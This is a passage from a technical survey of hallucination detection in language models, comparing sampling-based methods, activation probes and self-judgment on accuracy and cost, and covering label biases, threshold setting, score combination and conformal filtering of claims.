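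On medical topics that were not in the training data, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

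Yax and colleagues found that the arithmetic skill did not carry over to science or medicine, where the predictions of models trained on arithmetic followed consistency. Across all test questions, predictions tended to be closer to consistency the less a question resembled the training data. The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, plus a general ability to tell how settled their answer is. Only the general ability transferred, and it does not let them tell whether a firm belief is true.

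Yax and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may be undetectable from information inside the model. Their evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and larger models or models that reason may do better. The suggestion is more convincing for misconceptions than for the errors Simhi and colleagues studied. In those cases, the model can answer correctly when prompted differently, so its activations may still contain evidence against the wrong answer.

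## Accuracy and cost compared with repeated sampling and internal probes

Two other kinds of detector work without an outside source. Repeated sampling has the model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. It needs only the text, so a developer can use it on closed models, but each sample takes about as much computation as the original answer. Internal probes are small classifiers that read the model's activations. They add very little computation, but they require white-box access, and most of them need labeled answers for training.

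### Comparing a sentence with other samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared each sentence of an answer with 20 other answers to the same prompt. If the model knows a fact, most samples should repeat it. If it made the fact up, the samples should differ. The paper tests five ways to make the comparison:

- BERTScore measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample.
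- In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, and another answers them using the original text and then using each sample.
- The rarest-word version counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in the samples and uses the lowest count.
- An entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- In the prompt version, a language model replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether each sample supports the sentence.

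In the prompt version, a sentence's risk score is the share of samples that do not support it. If 12 of 20 samples support the Curie sentence, its risk is 0.4. A sample that leaves out the prize also counts as not supporting the sentence, so the risk can rise even if no sample gives a different year. The entailment version largely avoids this because it compares only the implication and contradiction scores, leaving out "neutral".

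For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found an error in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows average precision in percent, first for detecting false sentences and then for detecting true ones.

| Method | False sentences | True sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's mean log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
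| GPT-3's minimum token probability | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Samples, BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Samples, question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Samples, rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Samples, entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Samples, prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The entailment and prompt versions clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. The other three versions used 20 extra answers but were worse at finding false sentences than the minimum token probability, which used none. Sampling therefore helps only if the detector compares the samples well.

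Manakul and colleagues also fed GPT-3's passages to LLaMA 30B, an open model, and used its token probabilities instead. Mean log-probability then detected false sentences with an average precision of 75.4%, barely above chance, while entropy reached 80.8%. The researchers think a different model can assign low probability to common words just because it would have phrased the passage differently.

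### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if only the random seed changes. Their method samples ten answers and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and rescales the sums to add up to 1. With P(c) as the resulting probability of group c, semantic entropy is

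SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Suppose a model gives three answers about Curie's second Nobel Prize, with these invented probabilities:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| She won it in 1910. | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| It was in 1910. | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| She won it in 1911. | 0.30 | 0.375 |

The group for 1910 has a probability of 0.625 and the group for 1911 has 0.375, so the semantic entropy is 0.66. An entropy that treated all three wordings as different answers would be 1.08. If the third answer had also meant 1910, semantic entropy would have been 0, but the entropy over wordings would still have been 1.08. (In the actual method, the probability of each answer is normalized for length.)

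A simpler version counts the answers in each group and ignores their probabilities. In this example, the groups' shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is 0.64. It works with black-box access, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Semantic entropy, like ordinary entropy, is the same whichever answer the user receives, but it varies with how the sampled answers are grouped by meaning. In one example, some samples gave only the year a television service started and others gave the exact date. The method put them in different groups and raised a false alarm.

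Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% for P(True), 69.1% for ordinary entropy over the samples, and 68.7% for a classifier trained on activations. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they answered in one sentence without any documents. Semantic entropy did best at every model size, although P(True) improved as the models grew. The test included all wrong answers, even consistent errors that semantic entropy is not designed to detect. It omitted an important baseline, the perplexity of the main answer.

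### Sampling for long answers

Two samples of a biography can differ simply because one describes the person's family and the other their career. So for long answers, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into claims and write six questions about each. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three times in as few words as possible. A claim's risk score is the average semantic entropy of the answers across the six questions, counting the original claim as an additional answer to each question.

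Including the original claim makes the score depend on what the model wrote. If all three new answers to a question about Curie's prize are 1911, the entropy is 0 when the original claim also gives 1911, but 0.56 when it gives 1910.

The researchers tested this method on 150 claims, 45 of them false, about 21 people. The method had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or a plain question about whether the claim was likely to be true. But it needs about 20 model calls per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them.

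*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared this approach with simpler ones on five newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labeled each one using Wikipedia. The table shows the average AUROC (in percent) across the five models for the best version of each kind of score.

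| Claim score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the samples | 77 | 69 |
| Position in a graph of claims and samples | 77 | 69 |
| Verbalized confidence | 64 | 62 |
| Agreement among answers to a new question | 63 | 57 |

The first and simplest score uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each of ten sampled answers is to imply the claim, then averages the estimates. The graph method also splits the samples into claims, links every claim to the samples that imply it, and measures how central the claim is in the resulting network. Its AUROC was at most 1 point higher than plain entailment's in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

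Semantic entropy is in the last row, with averages of only 61% and 55%. The researchers attribute these poor results to how small the claims are. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor leads to a question about her profession, but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so the answers can disagree even when none of them is wrong. The comparison is also a little unfair to Farquhar and colleagues' method, which uses larger claims and asks six questions per claim instead of one.

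For an answer with 25 claims, plain entailment requires 11 extra generations (ten samples and one call to split the answer). The graph method requires 31, and the method that uses new questions requires 176. Using more than five samples improved the AUROC of plain entailment by less than 1 point, so six extra generations (five samples and the call to split the answer) are probably enough for that method.

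The same study also compared sampling with token probabilities for whole biographies by measuring how well each confidence score correlated with the share of true claims in the biography. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.56 for the length-normalized probability of the text and 0.68 for the average entailment score of its claims. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.56. For both Gemini models, the correlation was 0.03 for the text's probability, but for the entailment score it was 0.73 for Flash and 0.69 for Pro. Both Gemini models reason before they answer by default, which may explain the difference, but the study did not test them with reasoning switched off.

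### Reading the activations

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability,

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hope is that the activations contain information that the output probabilities do not show, such as whether the model recognizes a name.

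Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They chose entities over full claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, so a detector doesn't have to wait for the sentence to end, extract a claim and match it back to the answer. In the Curie sentence, the probe could flag "1910" as soon as the model produced it.

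For training data, the researchers had models write detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. Often only part of a marked passage is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the researchers gradually shift training from judging every token to judging only the highest-scoring token in each passage.

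On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 87%, and a version that also trained small additions to the model (LoRA) had 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did not work on long ones. The probes could also detect wrong answers in mathematics, although their training covered only entities.

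These figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, which are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as hallucinated if its search found too little information, so some true but obscure details are probably mislabeled, and a probe could score well by learning to flag obscurity.

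Probes may be usable even without access to the activations of the model being checked. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text from others, so a developer could run a closed model's answer through an open model and apply the probe to the open model's activations. A similar approach, using LLaMA's probabilities to check GPT-3's text, did poorly, but a trained probe can learn to ignore differences in phrasing.

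### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models, questions and labels. OpenHalDet, the benchmark behind the earlier perplexity results on 17 datasets, avoids this by evaluating 16 detectors on the same answers and labels. Li and colleagues used five samples per question for the sampling methods and trained the probes on 60% of each dataset. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering, in percent. Self-evaluation is a form of P(True), and SAPLMA and MIND are probes.

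| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-evaluation | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Verbalized confidence | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SAPLMA | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| MIND | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |

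Perplexity beat self-evaluation on both Llama models but lost to it on both Qwen models. The 10-point gap for Qwen3 8B is probably inflated by HotpotQA, where self-evaluation scored 96.9% and perplexity 53.1%. All of Qwen3 8B's scores on that dataset are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test set had very few right or very few wrong answers. Without HotpotQA, the gap is about 5 points.

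The ranking changes even more between tasks:

| Task and model | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT, entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| Multilingual reading, Llama 3.2 3B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 74.9 |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 77.4 | 56.2 |
| Math, Qwen3 8B | 63.0 | 77.3 | 68.2 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.9 | 59.3 | 70.0 |

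Some of these results are based on very little data. One of the two code datasets had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B. On those answers, self-evaluation scored 87% (95% confidence interval 73% to 97%) and perplexity scored 53% (30% to 77%).

Averaged over all 17 datasets, the best probe beat the best detector without internal access by 4 to 6 points on each of the four models. CCS, a probe that learns without labels, also uses internal access but averaged only 57% to 60%, below perplexity on every model. The successful probes had the advantage of training and testing on the same dataset. Farquhar and colleagues' trained classifier got worse when the training questions came from other datasets.

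Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet than in the original paper. On TriviaQA, which both studies used, it reached 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, while perplexity reached 91%. OpenHalDet used half as many samples and grouped them with a small entailment model, where Farquhar and colleagues had used GPT-3.5. It also included multiple-choice questions, and single-letter answers give an entailment model little meaning to compare. The low scores are partly a result of this implementation. Still, perplexity needs no samples, so a developer should test it before generating the samples that semantic entropy requires.

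The benchmark makes weak detectors look better than they are, because Li and colleagues used the test set to choose the direction of each score. None of the reported AUROCs is below 50%, and a detector that ranked answers backward, with an AUROC of 40%, would apparently be reported at 60%. In ordinary use, a developer would not know to reverse the scores. AUROCs between 50% and 60% are therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

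### What the methods cost

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors with Llama 3.2 3B on one graphics processor. The times are averages over four datasets and include preparing any evidence a detector needs, such as extra samples or activations.

| Detector | Extra generations per answer | Extra tokens per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
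| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68 | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 5 | 224 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 444 |

Semantic entropy took almost 100 times as long as perplexity, and nearly all of that time went into generating the samples. Comparing them took less than a tenth of a second per answer. A developer can generate samples in parallel to shorten the wait, but still has to pay for the tokens. In self-evaluation, the model wrote an average of 68 tokens per judgment in this test. It would be much faster if the first token were the verdict, as in the original P(True).

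The table leaves out the main cost of a probe, which is labeled data. In the cost test, SAPLMA trained on at most 60 answers per dataset and averaged an AUROC of 58%. With the full training sets, it averaged about 72% on the same four datasets. The size of the drop is uncertain because the cost test scored only about 20 answers per dataset, but a probe with little training data may well do worse than perplexity.

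Each sample from a reasoning model normally includes a new reasoning trace. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer, five more samples require about 25,000 tokens. Asking the model to judge its answer with little or no reasoning could take far less compute.

### Labels that reward the wrong detector

A detector's AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark which answers are false. Many tests create these labels by measuring how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues used this method for short phrases, counting an answer as correct if its word-overlap F1 score was above 0.5, but found that it fails for full sentences.

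Suppose the reference answer is "1911" and the model writes "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911". Only one of the nine words matches, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.2, and the test labels a true answer as false. If the model had written just "1911", the F1 score would have been 1.

This mistake favors some detectors over others. Labels based on word overlap mark long answers as false more often than short ones, and sequence log-probability also tends to be lower for long answers. The detector then matches the labels because both depend on length, and its AUROC rises even if it cannot detect errors. Searching for the reference answer anywhere in the text, as in the GURI tests, has the opposite bias, since a long answer has more chances to contain the right words by accident.

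Answer length can make a detector look better than it is, even if every label is right, so Gabriel and Wang checked for this, as did HALT. If length alone scores 70% and a detector scores 72%, the detector may have learned little beyond length. Its score should also separate right from wrong answers of similar length.

Many newer studies use a language model to judge answers, as OpenHalDet does with GPT-4o mini. This handles rewording much better than counting shared words. It is less suitable for code, where a correct program can look very different from the reference, and for summaries, where many different sentences are acceptable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers missing from the references can be hard to label. They also excluded answers in which the model said it did not know.

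Judges can disagree, especially about longer units of text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* used GPT-4o to repeat a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims but only 82% to 85% of the sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly true. Even when two models agree, both may be wrong, because they may share misconceptions or misread the reference text in the same way.

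Random labeling errors make all detectors look more alike. If a test has equal numbers of true and false answers and a share e of each group has the wrong label, a detector with a true AUROC of A appears to have

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2e).

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 90%, and one with a true AUROC of 80% gets 74%. Random errors don't change which detector scores higher on average, but they make the difference harder to see in a small test. Systematic errors, such as those caused by answer length, can reverse the ranking.

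### From small open models to frontier models

The most controlled evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers can read their probabilities and activations and have enough computing power to run many detectors on them. These tests can show that a method works in principle, how much computation it needs and whether its results depend on the task, but not which detector would be best for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

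On the seven OpenHalDet datasets with results for Llama 3.3 70B, self-evaluation averaged 74% and perplexity 72% with that model. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same datasets, perplexity averaged 74% and self-evaluation 72%. The change is small and the two models differ in more than size, but it fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that P(True) improved with scale.

Frontier models also make different errors from smaller models. A small model often lacks a fact entirely, and its sampled answers then vary. A larger model gets more of the easy questions right, so a larger share of its errors may involve obscure subjects, misconceptions or long chains of reasoning. It is unclear whether this makes detection harder, since sampling can reveal guesses but not learned misconceptions.

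The tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are the closest evidence for closed reasoning models. Agreement among samples separated true from false claims in biographies the models wrote with an AUROC of 76% to 79%, similar to the results for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4. The probability of the whole text was almost useless. None of these studies compares sampling with self-judgment on a flagship model from late 2026, so choosing between the two methods for such a model requires testing them on labeled answers from that model.

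## Choosing a threshold and combining scores

A developer also needs labeled answers to turn a detector's scores into decisions. A product can show a claim unchanged, flag it as doubtful, withhold it, or have it checked by a person or with a search engine. One threshold separates two of these actions, and a second allows a third. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, suggest blocking low-confidence answers or sending them to human reviewers, who would otherwise check a random sample.

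### Setting the threshold on labeled claims

In the earlier example, the two false claims have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the three true claims have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The best threshold depends on the developer's goal.

| Goal | Threshold | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 score | 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| False-alarm rate of at most 10% | 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
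| Precision of at least 60%, with the highest possible recall | 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Lowest cost, if a missed error costs more than a false alarm | 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Lowest cost, if a false alarm costs more | 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

F1 is convenient because it requires no further choices, but it ignores how serious a missed false claim is compared with a false alarm. It also depends heavily on how many claims are false. If 93% of claims are false, a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.96.

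A developer can set the threshold for a fixed false-alarm rate using only true claims, and that rate does not depend on how often the model is wrong. But fixing it doesn't control how many errors the detector catches. Fixing precision is useful if people review the flags, since precision determines how much of their work is wasted, but the precision at a given threshold changes with the share of false claims. A threshold chosen to meet either target may not meet it on new claims. Conformal filtering instead sets the threshold to keep the error rate on similar new data below a chosen level.

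### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being false, a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs F. Showing the claim has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper if

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag every claim with more than a 10% chance of being false. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should abstain.

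*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) builds the cut-off, τ, into its scoring. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ points, and abstaining scores 0. This is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, multiplied by 1 − τ, so the model should again answer only if its chance of being right is above τ.

The same reasoning can set two thresholds. Suppose the losses (invented figures) are 10 for a missed error, 4 for withholding a true claim, and 1 for a check that always gives the right verdict. Showing a claim has the lowest expected loss if its chance of being false is below 10%, and withholding it has the lowest if that chance is above 75%. The product should check everything in between.

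These formulas need a calibrated probability. If only 30% of the labeled claims with a risk score near 0.8 are false, the detector should treat 0.8 as 0.3. Platt scaling makes this correction with a fitted S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases. Both keep the scores in order, so AUROC can change only if they create ties.

A single calibration curve for all topics can leave a detector overconfident on some and underconfident on others. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore sort questions and answers into overlapping groups by meaning. Their program repeatedly corrects the group with the largest calibration error until the error is small in every group. Results were clearly worse without calibration on most datasets and measures. A developer who can't calibrate a score can instead add up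 the losses at each possible threshold on the labeled claims and choose the threshold with the smallest total.

### Plotting error against the share of answers kept

Coverage is the share of answers a product keeps, and selective risk is the share of those kept answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the threshold moves. Keeping only the one or two safest of the five claims above gives a selective risk of 0%. Keeping three gives 33%, keeping four gives 25%, and keeping all five gives 40%. Selective risk can therefore sometimes fall as coverage grows.

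The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes. Here the average of the five error rates is 20%, compared with 40% for a random order and 13% for a perfect one. The prediction–rejection ratio rescales the average so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This detector scores 0.75.

A developer usually cares about one part of the curve. On ARC-Challenge, Phalod found that Qwen2.5 7B had an error rate of 36.9% when keeping the 80% of answers with the highest average log-probability, and 27.1% when keeping the 80% with the highest P(True). The difference was much larger at a maximum error rate of 10%, where a developer could keep 0.9% of the answers using average log-probability and 46.3% using P(True).

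Accuracy after filtering means little without coverage, the share of answers kept. Bouchard and Chauhan raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on a set of open questions from 28% to 63% by keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.6, but that gain is less useful if few answers were left.

### How rare errors produce false alarms

A hypothetical detector catches 60% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 claims from each of two models, one that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 2% of the time.

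| Result | 10% of claims false | 2% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| True claims flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 40% | 11% |
| False claims among those not flagged | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 8 of 890 (0.9%) |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but with the better model about eight of every nine flags are false alarms. To reach 50% precision on that model while catching the same errors, the detector would have to flag no more than 1.2% of true claims.

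*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports measured rates for a similar task, in which models judged from memory whether bibliography entries were valid. In the test set, 54% of entries were fake or contained errors. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

| Model | Bad entries caught | Valid entries flagged | Precision, 54% bad | Precision, 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
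| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

If 2% of entries are bad, someone reviewing GPT-5.1's flags would check about 25 entries to find one bad one. Gemini has the best precision even though it misses more than half of the bad entries. When errors are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate by a few points can improve precision more than catching twice as many errors.

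### Combining probabilities, self-judgments and samples

Token probabilities, self-judgments and agreement among samples may fail on different answers, which is the main reason to combine them. The scores first need a common scale. Perplexity, for example, has no upper limit, while P(True) never exceeds 1, so perplexity could dominate a plain average of the two.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) combined up to 19 scores, using 100 labeled answers for calibration and training. The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio on trivia questions and school math problems.

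| Method | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, GPT-4o mini | Math, Llama 3 8B | Math, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of calibrated scores | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Averaging the raw scores was worse than using the best one alone. Calibration helped in all four cases, but on math the average was still worse than the best single score, probably because it gave weak scores the same weight as strong ones.

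UQLM, Bouchard and Chauhan's software, computes confidence as a weighted average of the scores, Σ wₖsₖ, using learned weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. It can choose the weights for the best AUROC and then set the threshold, or tune the weights and threshold together for the best F1. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, tuning them together gave a higher F1 than the best single score on only one of six question sets (0.62 against 0.58 on math problems). It tied on two and did slightly worse on three. F1 here treats correct answers as the positive class.

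Valentin and colleagues use logistic regression on the log-odds of the calibrated scores:

confidence = σ(b + Σ wₖ ln(sₖ / (1 − sₖ))).

Unlike an average, this lets scores reinforce each other. With b = 0 and both weights at 1, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 combine to 0.90. That would be too high if both scores reflected the same evidence, so training should reduce the weights of overlapping scores.

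On TriviaQA, the combination had an F1 of 0.911, compared with 0.861 for the best single score and 0.816 for putting every answer in the more common class. The gain was less than 0.01 on two other datasets, and on the fourth, BIG-bench, F1 fell from 0.647 to 0.597, although accuracy rose by 2 points.

Combining scores can also save computation. Valentin and colleagues try every set of scores that fits a given compute budget and keep the best one. In one test, P(True) combined with a few samples matched SelfCheckGPT using three model calls instead of nine.

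Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, ran the broadest test, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. The average gain was about 3 points across the 20 settings with short answers and 1 or 2 points on code. The researchers used the test answers to pick the best single score, which a developer could not do, but they also report the best of four ways to combine scores. Calibration was more consistent, with an error of at most 0.06 for the best combination in every setting. Logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 labeled answers.

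Combining more scores does not always improve detection. A combination of six token-probability scores beat the best single one in only 11 of 20 settings, probably because all six summarize the same numbers. Gabriel and Wang found only small gains from adding agreement among samples to first-token confidence, because the two are correlated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, combining the scores that used only the text gave an AUROC of 85.7%, and adding the other scores lowered it to 82.2%.

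### The multiple-testing rule

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores without learning weights. If a detector used four separate thresholds and flagged an answer whenever any score crossed its own, false alarms would add up. Their rule corrects for this in three steps:

1. Collect n questions that the model answers correctly and compute all K risk scores for each.
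2. For a new question, convert each score into a p-value, (1 + m) / (1 + n), where m is the number of collected questions that score at least as high. A small p-value means that the score would be unusual for a correct answer.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the question if, for any j, the j-th one is at most αj / (K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and ε is a small safety margin. With four scores, α = 10% and no margin, the cut-offs are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The method flags a question with p-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20 because the third is below 0.036. None of these scores would have been enough alone, since a single p-value must be at most 0.012 to trigger a flag.

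The rule keeps false alarms below α with high probability if new correct answers resemble the collected ones and n is large enough. The researchers say the 1,000 questions in their main experiments are too few for a strong guarantee. They adjusted the cut-offs to produce a false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, the rule caught more hallucinations than the best single score in three of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. In the other five, it caught up to 4.4 points fewer. Its AUROC was the highest in six of the eight, so a better overall ranking may not help at the threshold a product uses.

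The rule mainly protected against a bad choice of score. Similarity of wording among samples was the best score for two models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, but for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA it caught only 30% of hallucinations, compared with 86% for the combined rule. All four scores compared 20 sampled answers, so the experiments did not test the rule on self-judgments. The labels also came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap at which an answer counts as correct is difficult to choose.

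### When a threshold stops working

Bakman and colleagues tested whether thresholds carry over to new topics. For each target recall between 0% and 100%, they set a threshold on 500 labeled answers and measured recall on 1,000 trivia questions. The table shows the average difference between measured and target recall, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B.

| Score | Set on other trivia questions | Set on Natural Questions | Set on math problems |
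|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Mean log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Verbalized confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

The threshold for P(True) was reliable on similar questions but badly off when the questions changed from math to trivia. Verbalized confidence missed its recall targets even when the topic stayed the same, probably because the model stated so few different values that no threshold could produce most levels of recall. Telling the models to be confident made many scores less useful, while typos and earlier messages in the chat had little effect on most scores.

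A change in the error rate can be just as harmful. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tuned thresholds for the best F1 score on answers from four small models. The models were wrong on 93% of TruthfulQA questions, 74% of general questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. Thresholds from either of the first two sets averaged an F1 score of 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.82 on the general questions, but 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05 respectively, so even the high scores are unimpressive. The ARC-Challenge result is very uncertain because that set had only five wrong answers.

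A new model can require a new threshold even if the prompt stays the same. In Kim and colleagues' test, one prompt led to false-alarm rates between 5% and 70%, depending on the model. Trained detectors may need more than a new threshold. When *CHORD* (2026) moved three activation-based detectors from one model to another, their AUROC fell close to chance. Changing the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change how a detector ranks outputs.

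Answer length causes a similar problem within a single model. Long answers tend to have a lower sequence log-probability, so a fixed threshold on that score flags them more often. Dividing by length does not remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* found that perplexity and mean entropy tended to fall as answers from Llama 3.1 8B got longer, so a threshold tuned on short answers may flag too few long ones.

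The paper's correction fits a straight line to the scores as a function of length and subtracts the predicted value from each score. For translations, whose quality hardly depended on length, this requires no labels. For math problems, longer answers were wrong more often, so the method also uses labeled answers to estimate that trend and adds it back to the score.

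## Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

Conformal filtering removes low-scoring claims, as an ordinary threshold does, but also guarantees that the remaining answer has no errors with at least a chosen probability. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted it from conformal prediction, a statistical method for making predictions with a known error rate. The filter works with any confidence score for claims, including those based on token probabilities.

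### Setting the cutoff

The developer first chooses α, the highest acceptable probability that a filtered answer still contains a false claim. The method also needs n answers with a true-or-false label on every claim. It then has three steps:

1. For each labeled answer, find the safe threshold, which is the lowest value above which every claim is true. If the answer contains false claims, this is the highest confidence score among them. If it contains none, the safe threshold is 0.
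2. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cutoff.
3. In every new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff.

(Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims exactly at the cutoff, which matters only when scores are tied.)

Suppose nine labeled answers have safe thresholds of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. The new answer is the Curie sentence, with a confidence of 0.97 for the birthplace, 0.90 for the birth year and 0.55 for the false claim about the prize.

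| α | Rank | Cutoff | Curie claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.40 | All three |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.70 | Birthplace and birth year |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.85 | Birthplace and birth year |
| 0.05 | 10 | None | None |

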